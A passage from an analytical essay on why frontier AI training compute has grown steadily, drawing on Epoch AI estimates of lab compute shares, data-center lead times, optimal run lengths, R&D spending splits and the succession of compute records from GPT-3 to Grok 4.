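| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
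| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but buyers hadn't installed them all. The figure of 16 million assumes that installation takes three months. If it takes six, only about 12 million were running, and the five labs' share was about half. Epoch AI concluded that the share was probably under half. The other chips ran recommendation systems at Google and Meta, smaller developers' models, and image, video and biology models, among other things.

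This leaves the labs room to grow faster than the industry for a few years. Suppose that two of them together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. Epoch AI, which devised the example, rounds the last figure to about 80%. Half a year or so later the two labs would have all the world's AI compute, and their growth would have to drop from 4× to 3×. If all five labs quadrupled their compute each year from a combined 38%, they would reach that point in little more than three years.

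Each lab also has slack of its own. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. At one-third utilization, all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed about 4.5×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. Steady chip supply therefore doesn't guarantee steady growth in the size of training runs, since a lab with this much slack can set a compute record in a poor year for chip supply or choose not to in a good one.

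### Why bigger projects take longer

A lab that can't rent enough computing capacity has to have more built. Lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that lengthening lead times would soon slow the growth of compute, because larger projects depend on parts of the supply chain that take longer to expand.

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
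|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips within days, enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Buying tens of thousands takes longer; for example, Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s. Upgrading a chip factory is slow because ASML's machines arrive 12 to 18 months after the order and then need installing and tuning. TSMC's new factory in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, and permits can add time.

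From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. These delays accumulate if investors wait for the results of one expansion before paying for the next. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 after allowing for longer lead times.

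A simple calculation gives about the same delay. Each 2.2-fold increase is 0.34 orders of magnitude, so it adds about four months to the lead time. If the first increase takes 12 months, the next four take 16, 20, 24 and 28. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion then takes a little over nine years instead of just over five, and growth slows from 2.2× a year to about 1.4×.

Lead times of this kind slow growth as projects get bigger, so they would produce a flattening curve on a logarithmic chart and can't explain a straight line. The largest runs went from rented chips to data centers costing billions of dollars, while growth in record training compute slowed only from 4.5× a year to 3.9×. Longer lead times may have contributed to that slowdown, but any effect on training runs so far has been small.

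The estimate is uncertain. xAI built Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, or build several sites at once. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's five new data centers use power connections, permits and equipment that different companies already controlled. Investors might also stop waiting for each result if they could predict the returns better. Epoch AI allowed that the increase might be only four months per tenfold, which would move the trillion-dollar date in the calculation above from 2035 to about 2032.

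A lab can avoid the wait for construction by renting from a competitor. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Building that much capacity would normally take two or three years. As long as the labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, they can expand by taking over existing computers, so construction times limit them less.

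### Lead times and shortages in 2026

The predicted slowdown in the labs' compute growth hadn't arrived by late 2026. By the calculation above, OpenAI's growth should have fallen to about 1.8× a year after the first year, but the company planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending was growing 4× a year. These figures somewhat overstate the growth in computing power, because chip rental prices also rose.

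Construction has kept up better than the argument suggested. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about 2.1 years to build, near the bottom of the range in the table. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and by November 2026 Colossus 2 had 1.5 million. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The forecasts measure different things, but they suggest that the project's schedule has moved earlier.

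Total chip supply didn't speed up to match the labs' spending. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists 2.6× growth in computing capacity in a year. Growth in quarterly sales may have slowed further since 2024, though Epoch AI found that the slowdown wasn't statistically significant and might be a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Some parts of the industry still grew abruptly. For example, shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

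AI chips were scarce in 2026 because demand was growing faster than supply. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the team behind Nvidia's Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) that even Nvidia's researchers couldn't get enough chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told him they were sold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that large cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. Part of the money was going to leases and power contracts for later years. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported that by June the constraints on AI chips extended to memory, packaging and lithography.

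Much of the extra demand came from using AI rather than training it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Chips can't be used for training while they're handling customers' requests. When Epoch AI predicted the slowdown in 2025, it thought labs might keep training compute growing 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their computers. OpenAI instead reduced the share of its compute used for research and training, from more than half in 2024 to about half in 2025.

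Construction may also now limit how far a developer can get ahead of the trend. If every chip in Colossus 2, the world's largest data center, trained a single model for 145 days at a sustained 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, the run would total about 7.5×10²⁷ FLOP, or 15 times the compute of Grok 4. Such a run could finish at the end of April 2027, when a line rising 5× a year from Grok 4 reaches about 9×10²⁷ FLOP, so the model would fall slightly below the trend. A run far above the trend today would need more computing power than any single site can supply, whereas GPT-4 needed only a tiny fraction of the chips on sale when OpenAI trained it. Developers could go further by linking several sites, training for longer or using less precise arithmetic.

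## Testing whether labs' choices about run size keep growth steady

Labs rarely come close to those physical limits in a single run. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could complete more than 20 such runs every month. At that pace, it would match the compute of Grok 4 in about five weeks. The size of a run is therefore partly a choice. If labs habitually choose moderate increases, their caution could keep growth steady even when budgets and chip deliveries fluctuate.

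Jaime Sevilla gave Filan two reasons why labs might behave this way. He credited the first to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had described scaling as "a bit of an art". A long run can go badly wrong, so a developer should work up through larger and larger models to learn which techniques still work at scale. The second reason was that labs benefit from waiting, because better methods and chips make the same run cheaper later.

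### Learning to scale in steps

Small runs help a lab predict a large one. The lab trains several small models and fits a scaling law to them. If E is the error that more training can still reduce and C is compute, the law is usually

log E = a – b × log C

where a and b come from the fit. The lab then extends the line to the compute of the planned run.

The prediction gets worse as the jump gets larger, for two reasons. Random differences between the small runs make the slope uncertain, and a slightly wrong slope matters more further out. With n small runs that scatter around the line by s, the typical prediction error is

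s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/Q)

where d is the distance from the middle of the small runs to the planned run in orders of magnitude, and Q is the sum of the small runs' squared distances from their middle. The true relationship may also bend, in which case a straight line is the wrong shape and the error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

Suppose a lab has five small runs spread evenly over two orders of magnitude. The table compares random scatter of 0.5% with a bend that moves the small runs at most 0.5% from the best-fitting straight line.

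| Jump beyond the largest small run | Typical error from scatter | Error from the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 100× | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| 1,000× | 1.4% | 15.5% |

Scatter hardly matters, even for a thousandfold jump. The bend matters much more, and with only five runs the lab could easily mistake it for noise. If the lab expected each tenfold increase in compute to cut the error by 10%, an unfavorable bend of this size would remove under a third of the expected benefit of a tenfold jump but nearly half that of a thousandfold jump. A lab that scales up tenfold at a time can refit the line before paying for the next increase.

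tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight text-only versions of Meta's Llama 3 to relate compute to test scores, then predicted how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4 with ten times the compute. Meta released all eight within eight months of 2024, so its methods probably changed little between them. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or better, so the comparison doesn't suggest that scaling had failed. The check is rough, because it uses one company's models to judge another's and because Epoch AI's two conflicting estimates put GPT-4.5 at either three or ten times GPT-4's compute.

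A lab can correctly predict a model's error and still be disappointed with the product, as OpenAI apparently was with GPT-4.5. Josh You told Transformer he believed the company thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Failures also interrupt larger runs more often. When Meta trained its OPT language model on 128 servers, failures kept the team from training for more than a day or two at a time, according to the logbook cited in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). If servers fail independently at the same rate, a cluster 100 times larger would stop every 15 to 30 minutes. A lab has to make its hardware more reliable or its software better at recovering before such a run is practical.

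OpenAI had to solve a problem of this kind for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). OpenAI staff said the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance.

These are good reasons not to attempt a thousandfold jump, but labs can still choose from a wide range of smaller ones, including OpenAI's hundredfold increases between generations. As with investors who fund expansion in stages, the size of the steps doesn't determine the yearly growth rate, which also depends on how often labs take them. You told Transformer that a hundredfold step every two years was unrealistic but that one every three years might be feasible. In his account, how soon OpenAI can take its next step depends on the supply of computers. A lab can also take several steps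 in unreleased experiments, and outsiders then see only a large jump.

### The value of waiting

The second suggestion leads to a formula for the best length of a training run. Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and a fixed release date, and buys its chips on the day training starts. An earlier start gives it more time to train, but with older chips and older methods. If these inputs improve at a continuous rate g, then a run that starts T years before release uses inputs only e^(–gT) times as good as those available on the release date. The useful compute it achieves is therefore proportional to

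T × e^(–gT)

The derivative with respect to T is

(1 – gT) × e^(–gT)

which is positive while T is below 1/g and negative above it. The best run length is therefore

T = 1/g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which gives g = 0.281. If only chips improved, the best run would last 3.55 years.

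Improving training methods shorten the best run length considerably, because a lab largely commits to a method at the start. An earlier study found that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition fell 44-fold over seven years, a rate of 0.541 per year. Adding this to the earlier rate gives 0.822, which reduces the best length to 1.22 years. Epoch AI later replaced these figures with yearly gains of threefold from methods and 1.35-fold from chips. The combined rate is then 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

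A growing budget is another reason to start a run late, since a lab that waits can buy more chips. This reason disappears if the lab can add chips to a run as it buys them, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering effort.

| What improves over time | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips and methods, newer estimates | 8.6 months |
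| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | 6.5 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, adding chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Training runs somewhat shorter or longer than the optimum do almost as well. Under the newer estimates, a run of six months or a year achieves 94% as much useful compute as one of the optimal length, 8.6 months. A three-month run achieves 67%, a two-year run 46%, and a ten-year run about 0.003%.

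Sevilla illustrated the danger of a ten-year run with the race to sequence the human genome. He recalled that a later project with better technology beat one that had started years earlier. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* remembered instead that the older project switched to its rival's method and that the two finished a first draft at about the same time. Another commenter noted that labs regularly save the state of a training run and can resume it with better methods. To the extent that this works, a lab that starts early loses less than the formula implies.

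### How long real runs last

Actual runs are shorter than most of these limits. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a study from a 2023 mentoring program, tested the model mainly on 95 runs and found that the longest took six months. OpenAI's GPT-4 run reportedly lasted 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI estimates 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5.

The 2023 study also found little sign that labs choose run lengths by this reasoning. On average, labs used chips that were 2.5 years old, which provided about half as much computing power per dollar as the best available. Among the larger runs, longer ones still delivered more operations per dollar, so many labs could have gained by training longer. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that chips and methods improve in jumps too unpredictable to plan around.

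The formula also wrongly counts the full price of the chips as the cost of a single run, even though the lab can use them for something else afterward. A late start is therefore cheaper than the formula implies, and a lab that rents has even more reason to train briefly on a large number of chips. In an update to the study, a researcher at Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the downside of releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of around a year to hold, as long as chips and methods keep improving this fast.

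Frontier training runs can't keep lengthening indefinitely. If they keep growing by 1.4× a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Beyond that limit, a lab would lose more by using outdated chips and methods than it would gain from the extra training time. Once runs stopped lengthening, growth in training compute would slow from 5× to about 3.6× a year, unless something else made up for the loss.

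Redwood Research gave reasons in 2025 to expect this sooner. It guessed that better methods had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 4.5 each year, including improvements that make a model more useful without reducing its prediction error. At that rate, the best length for a training run would be about 6.7 months, and runs might get shorter.

Waiting therefore limits the length of a run but does little to explain how much a lab spends on it. If all labs trained for the best length, run length would stop contributing to growth, and compute would grow only through larger budgets and better chip performance per dollar. A dollar buys more useful compute next year than it does now, which Filan called a "reverse interest rate". If that were the only consideration, a lab would never start training. The formula avoids this by assuming a release date, which in practice depends on customers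 and competitors.

### What labs do with the rest of their compute

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of this went to research and development and $2 billion to inference, or running finished models for customers. The split is approximate because it relies on press reports of investor documents and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. The final training runs of released models cost around $500 million, or 7% of the total.

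GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The midpoints of these ranges and of the estimated training time imply a cost of about $390 million. The chip and time estimates also help decide between Epoch AI's two conflicting estimates of GPT-4.5's compute, 6.4×10²⁵ and 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP. At a sustained 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, even the smallest cluster and shortest run would have performed 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, which favors the higher estimate.

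In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether other companies had the same pattern. They used the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before selling shares in Hong Kong. Epoch AI has a similar breakdown for Anthropic, based on press reports.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of the two | Final runs as share of R&D |
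|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 10% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 23% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12% |

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the last column covers a full year of spending. The rest of the R&D compute goes to experiments, generating training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu suggested that a company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some experiments, which would leave more compute for final runs. MiniMax fits that explanation, but Z.ai doesn't. They also warned that chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

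Anthropic still puts most of its compute into R&D. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that labs publish how they divide their compute. During one week in July 2026, research carried out by AI took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work took about 6%, according to company figures reported by EconoTimes. Neither figure shows how much went to a final training run.

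With this much slack, a lab could keep its runs growing even if its total compute stayed flat for a year. GPT-4.5 took roughly 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024. If that total had then stayed flat for a year, OpenAI could still have made its next run five times larger by raising the share to about 40%. Another fivefold increase after a second flat year would have required nearly 200%. The slack could therefore sustain this growth for about a year and a half without new capacity, but would leave very little compute for experiments.

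For slack to steady the trend, labs would have to raise the final run's share when compute is scarce and lower it when compute is plentiful. The second half of this fits 2023 and 2024, when chip sales surged and the largest runs grew much less. But a lab could lower the share for many reasons that have nothing to do with the trend, and experiments are becoming a stronger competitor for chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

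(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of research labor, each additional chip used for research becomes about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as valuable. A lab with faster researchers therefore has good reason to give them more compute, even if that leaves less for its next final run.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's decision about GPT-5 shows how these competing uses can lead a lab to depart from the trend. Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer prepares it for use, increasingly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training software makes successful approaches more likely.

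According to Epoch AI, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until around September 2024. New techniques for reasoning models then made post-training so productive that tripling it improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining did. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add only $4 million. Alternatively, a developer could use the new techniques to match the original model's performance with only $20 million of pretraining. The numbers are rough and depend on the test, but they show why OpenAI could train a better model with less compute.

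They don't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning experiments take longer and cost more on a large model, and developers need many suitable tasks to train the model on. OpenAI also had reason to hurry, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.

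Running costs may have mattered too. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5 at 15 times the price of the older, smaller GPT-4o for input text and 10 times for output text. Epoch AI is unsure how important this was, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

Data may have been a further obstacle. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* quotes the model's developers as saying "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". They thought the shortage was now of good training text. You's estimate that another hundredfold increase in training compute would have tied up half of OpenAI's chips suggests that compute would have become a constraint again at larger scales. Either way, OpenAI had the chips to exceed GPT-4.5's training compute and saw a better use for them.

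### How reinforcement learning changed the count

The fall in training compute could reverse quickly, because post-training grew from such a small base. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could scale it up tenfold every four months. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training, a total of 101. If it cuts pretraining to 10, the total drops to 11. At the estimated growth rate for post-training, the total then reaches 20 after four months, 110 after eight and 1,010 after a year. The lab is below its original total for most of that year but ends it at ten times that total. Epoch AI expected such rapid growth to last little more than a year, since labs would then be increasing their whole training budget.

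It is hard to tell how far this has gone, because analysts measure reinforcement learning in different ways. Redwood Research guessed that the reinforcement learning for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, took as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining. Epoch AI assumed that the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's early reasoning models, including a preview of o3, used only 1% to 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on, or at most 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP.

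The two estimates are compatible if chips sit idle more during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. Chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating text, which they do less efficiently than pretraining. In their main account, Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, a chip performs less than half as many operations per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so Redwood's guess comes to a little under 10²⁵ FLOP.

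Analysts also have to decide whether to count the model's practice attempts as training. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so leaving out generation lowers the total by a quarter if the developer trains on every token. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, the full count is 26 operations per parameter for each token kept, more than four times the 6 for learning alone. AlphaGo Zero's compute estimate fell about 200-fold, presumably because of the same question. Some developers may also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious which model's total should include that compute.

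### Whether later models returned to the trend

GPT-4.5 was already roughly eight months behind the trend. Even at 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP, it used about a third of the compute it would have used if growth had continued at 5× a year from GPT-3. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5 and that growth would return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long. Josh You told the publication Transformer that he didn't expect another pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

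By mid-2026, Epoch AI still knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's that would confirm a return to the trend, and evidence from Anthropic suggests growth had not returned to it. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the company's chief science officer, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. By the middle of that year, the trend line from Grok 4 was at least 25 times higher than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of these Claude models also wouldn't count toward the roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI had earlier extrapolated for the start of 2027.

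This doesn't rule out one very large Claude model, since "most" can include many small ones. The comparison also depends on Anthropic and Epoch AI counting reinforcement learning in the same way. But Anthropic had enough chips for larger runs. At $2 per H100 per hour and the sustained speed used above, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, less than 2% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. A lab's compute spending can therefore grow 4× a year, the rate found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, while most of its models stay well below the trend.

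### Why caution works in only one direction

Both of Sevilla's reasons give labs an incentive not to jump far ahead of the trend. A model trained with ten times the compute the trend predicts arrives about 17 months early. If better chips and methods together cut the cost of an equally good model fourfold each year, waiting those 17 months would have reduced it to about a seventh. The lab would also have had time to test its methods at intermediate sizes.

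Grok 4 shows the risk of relying on size. Transformer reported that Grok 4, despite its record compute, wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result with money because better algorithms are harder to find.

Labs that fall behind the trend face no similar inherent penalty. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. A lab may return to larger runs once cheaper improvements run out, which is why Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said that pretraining was "waiting for reasoning to catch up". When it returns depends on how long each new technique keeps producing improvements, and researchers can find another technique at any time.

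Labs' choices therefore help explain why no model has used a hundred times more compute than the trend would suggest, at least since runs became expensive. But they can't explain why the largest runs have kept growing by 4× to 5× a year, because when one lab decides that a smaller run is the better investment, the record rises only if another lab decides to train something larger.

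## Testing whether the small number of frontier developers matters

Very few organizations train models near record size, so one company's change of plan can delay the next record or make it much larger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the notable models released each year that were trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The median since 2010 is three a year.

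If each developer's choices vary independently with standard deviation s, the average over n developers has standard deviation s/√n. The average would vary 4% as much as a single developer's choices with 500 developers, and 45% as much with five. The compute record depends on a single run, so it is even more sensitive to one developer's choices than an average is. Growth should therefore be less steady when there are few developers, unless their choices or release dates are linked in a way that cancels the variation.

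### How a few developers could steady the record

Growth may look steady because labs take turns setting the record for training compute. Suppose each of five labs releases a large model only every 30 months, using 56 times as much compute as its last one. Each lab's compute then grows by an average of 5× a year, but in large jumps. If the labs' releases are six months apart, the record rises 2.2-fold every six months, which looks much smoother. If all five release in the same month, the record is as jumpy as any one lab's compute.

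Labs also buy from the same suppliers and know the same methods, so they can reach a similar scale at a similar time without watching one another. *Slowdown After 2028* says Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were both pretrained in 2024, on about 100,000 H100s each, and the two came out ten days apart in February 2025. Meta built a cluster of the same size in late 2024. However, Epoch AI notes that Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed model of 2025, on only 32,000 H100s and never released it. Behemoth's training used an estimated 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP, between a ninth and a seventh of Grok 3's. Shared suppliers gave these labs similar clusters, but their training runs still differed in scale. Shared suppliers also tend to make releases coincide, which works against labs taking turns.

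The remaining possibility is that labs deliberately match their rivals. In a simple model, each new record is k times the last one, so after n records

Rₙ = R₀ × kⁿ

If each record uses k times as much compute as the last and τ years pass between records, compute grows by a factor of k^(1/τ) a year. This gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the line could have any slope because the model doesn't determine k or τ. With a new record every six months, compute grows 4× a year if each record doubles the last, 1.4× if each is 20% larger, and 100× if each is ten times larger.

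Adding lead times doesn't explain why compute grows at one rate rather than another. A lab that starts planning a year before release has to beat the record it expects at release, not today's. If every lab expects the record to grow fivefold by then, each plans a run at least five times the current record, and the expectation comes true. The same would happen if every lab expected twofold growth.

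Matching also keeps labs close to one another, but they can drift together away from a fixed trend line. Each lab starts from the latest record, so an unusually large or small step shifts every later record. If the step size k typically varies by a factor of 2, then after six records the labs will typically be off the original path by a factor of about 5, or a year's growth.

### Growth within single companies

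Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the largest models of three companies, using data up to May 2024.

| Models | Start of data | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frontier (top 10) | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× (90%) |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1× (90%) |
| OpenAI | August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2× (90%) |
| Meta | July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1× (80%) |

The similar rates suggest that something links the companies. If one lab had grown 4× a year and another 6×, their compute would have diverged 58-fold over a decade. But Epoch AI chose these companies partly because they had trained two of the three largest models of the time, so a company that had grown only 2× a year would have been left out. Meta's higher rate probably reflects catching up, since growing 7.1× a year instead of 5.3× for nearly nine years closes a 13-fold gap. OpenAI's interval is too wide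 to show much, and counting only its flagship GPT models changes the estimate to 10.9×, with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×.

The scatter around the trends is more informative than the growth rates. The cross-validated error is 1.37 for Google DeepMind's models and 0.74 for the whole frontier when it includes the AlphaGo models. These errors mean that the company's models typically lie a factor of 15 from their own trend, while the frontier's lie a factor of 7 from theirs. The field has been steadier than this one large company, which is what we would expect if labs take turns at the frontier, although choosing the largest models from a wider pool also reduces scatter.

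The labs' total computing power has grown more evenly than the compute used in their training runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, total computing power grew 5.7× at Anthropic in 2025, 4.5× at OpenAI, 4.0× at Meta's lab, 3.8× at Google DeepMind and 3.1× at SpaceXAI. That year, OpenAI released a flagship model that took less compute to train than its predecessor. The figures for Google and Meta depend heavily on assumptions about how much of each company's computing power goes to its AI lab, and Epoch AI calls its 2024 assumption for DeepMind "a fairly unprincipled guess".

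Labs watch one another's capacity. An OpenAI memo for investors estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, against OpenAI's 1.9. But a lab that knows it is behind may choose to stay there. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that "we're spending somewhat less than some of the other players" (quoted in Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). He presented this as the responsible choice, while Kim thought Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand. Anthropic's compute spending has since grown faster than OpenAI's, after a surge in customers. The order of events suggests that Anthropic was responding to its own sales at least as much as to OpenAI's lead.

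### Who held the record

These are the main records since GPT-3. The figure for Megatron-Turing NLG is approximate, and the two for Grok 3 are Epoch AI's conflicting estimates.

| Model | Developer | Release | FLOP | Increase | Months since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10²³ | – | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | about 10²⁴ | about 3× | 16 |
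| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5×10²⁴ | about 2.5× | 6 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 8× | 11 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0×10²⁵ | 2.4× | 9 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5–4.6×10²⁶ | 7–9× | 14 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 1.1–1.4× | 5 |

On average, the record rose 3.4-fold every ten months. The individual steps range from 1.1× to 9×, so developers haven't consistently aimed slightly above the last record. Larger steps tended to follow longer waits, with a correlation of about 0.65 between the length of the wait and the logarithm of the step. Under the simple matching model, there would be no such link, because k stays the same however old the record is. But a developer that sizes its run by the chips it can get would take larger steps after longer waits, since supply keeps growing in the meantime. This is only weak evidence for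 shared supply over matching, because with six steps a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

Five of the six new records came from a developer other than the current holder. Chance could produce a similar share even if rivals didn't respond to losing the lead. If five equally capable labs set records at random, a lab other than the holder would set four in five of them.

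Removing one developer at a time shows how much the line depends on each.

- Without OpenAI, it would have taken well over a year longer for the record to reach GPT-3's level, and nine months longer to reach GPT-4's. Gemini Ultra would then have brought it back to where it really was.
- Without Google, the record would have reached Gemini Ultra's level 14 months later, with Grok 3. The gap would have been small for much of that time, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B came within a quarter of Gemini Ultra's compute by mid-2024.
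- Without xAI, GPT-4.5 would have held the record in July 2025 with about 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP, on the higher estimate. Average growth since GPT-3 would have been 3.6× a year instead of 4.2×.

So losing any one developer would have delayed the record by months rather than years, as long as another large run was on its way. This assumes the remaining labs would have acted the same way, which is doubtful. According to Epoch AI, Google's leaders in 2023 saw products such as ChatGPT as an existential threat to the company's search business. Without OpenAI, Google might not have trained Gemini Ultra so soon.

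The next large training run was not certain either. In a December 2023 brief outlined in CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, Andrew Lohn noted that the compute of the largest models had been growing more slowly since the start of the decade, and that demand for them seemed to be slowing. Gemini Ultra then held the compute record until a company less than two years old broke it.

### Whether xAI jumped above the line or landed on it

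Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It trained Grok 2, released in August 2024, on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that this took 3.0×10²⁵ FLOP, less than Gemini Ultra had taken eight months earlier. xAI's Colossus cluster opened in September 2024 and cost about $6 billion that year. xAI said it trained Grok 3 with around 15 times the compute of Grok 2, and Epoch AI based the 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP in its table *Compute-intensive models* on that statement.

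A fair test of whether xAI landed on the trend needs a line drawn without its models. A line through GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra rises 4.2× a year, reaching 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP when Grok 2 was released, 2.8×10²⁶ for Grok 3 and 5.0×10²⁶ for Grok 4. Grok 2's training compute was 4.5 times smaller than the line's value. Grok 3's was 1.2 to 1.7 times the line's value, which put it two to four months ahead of the trend, and Grok 4's was almost exactly on the line.

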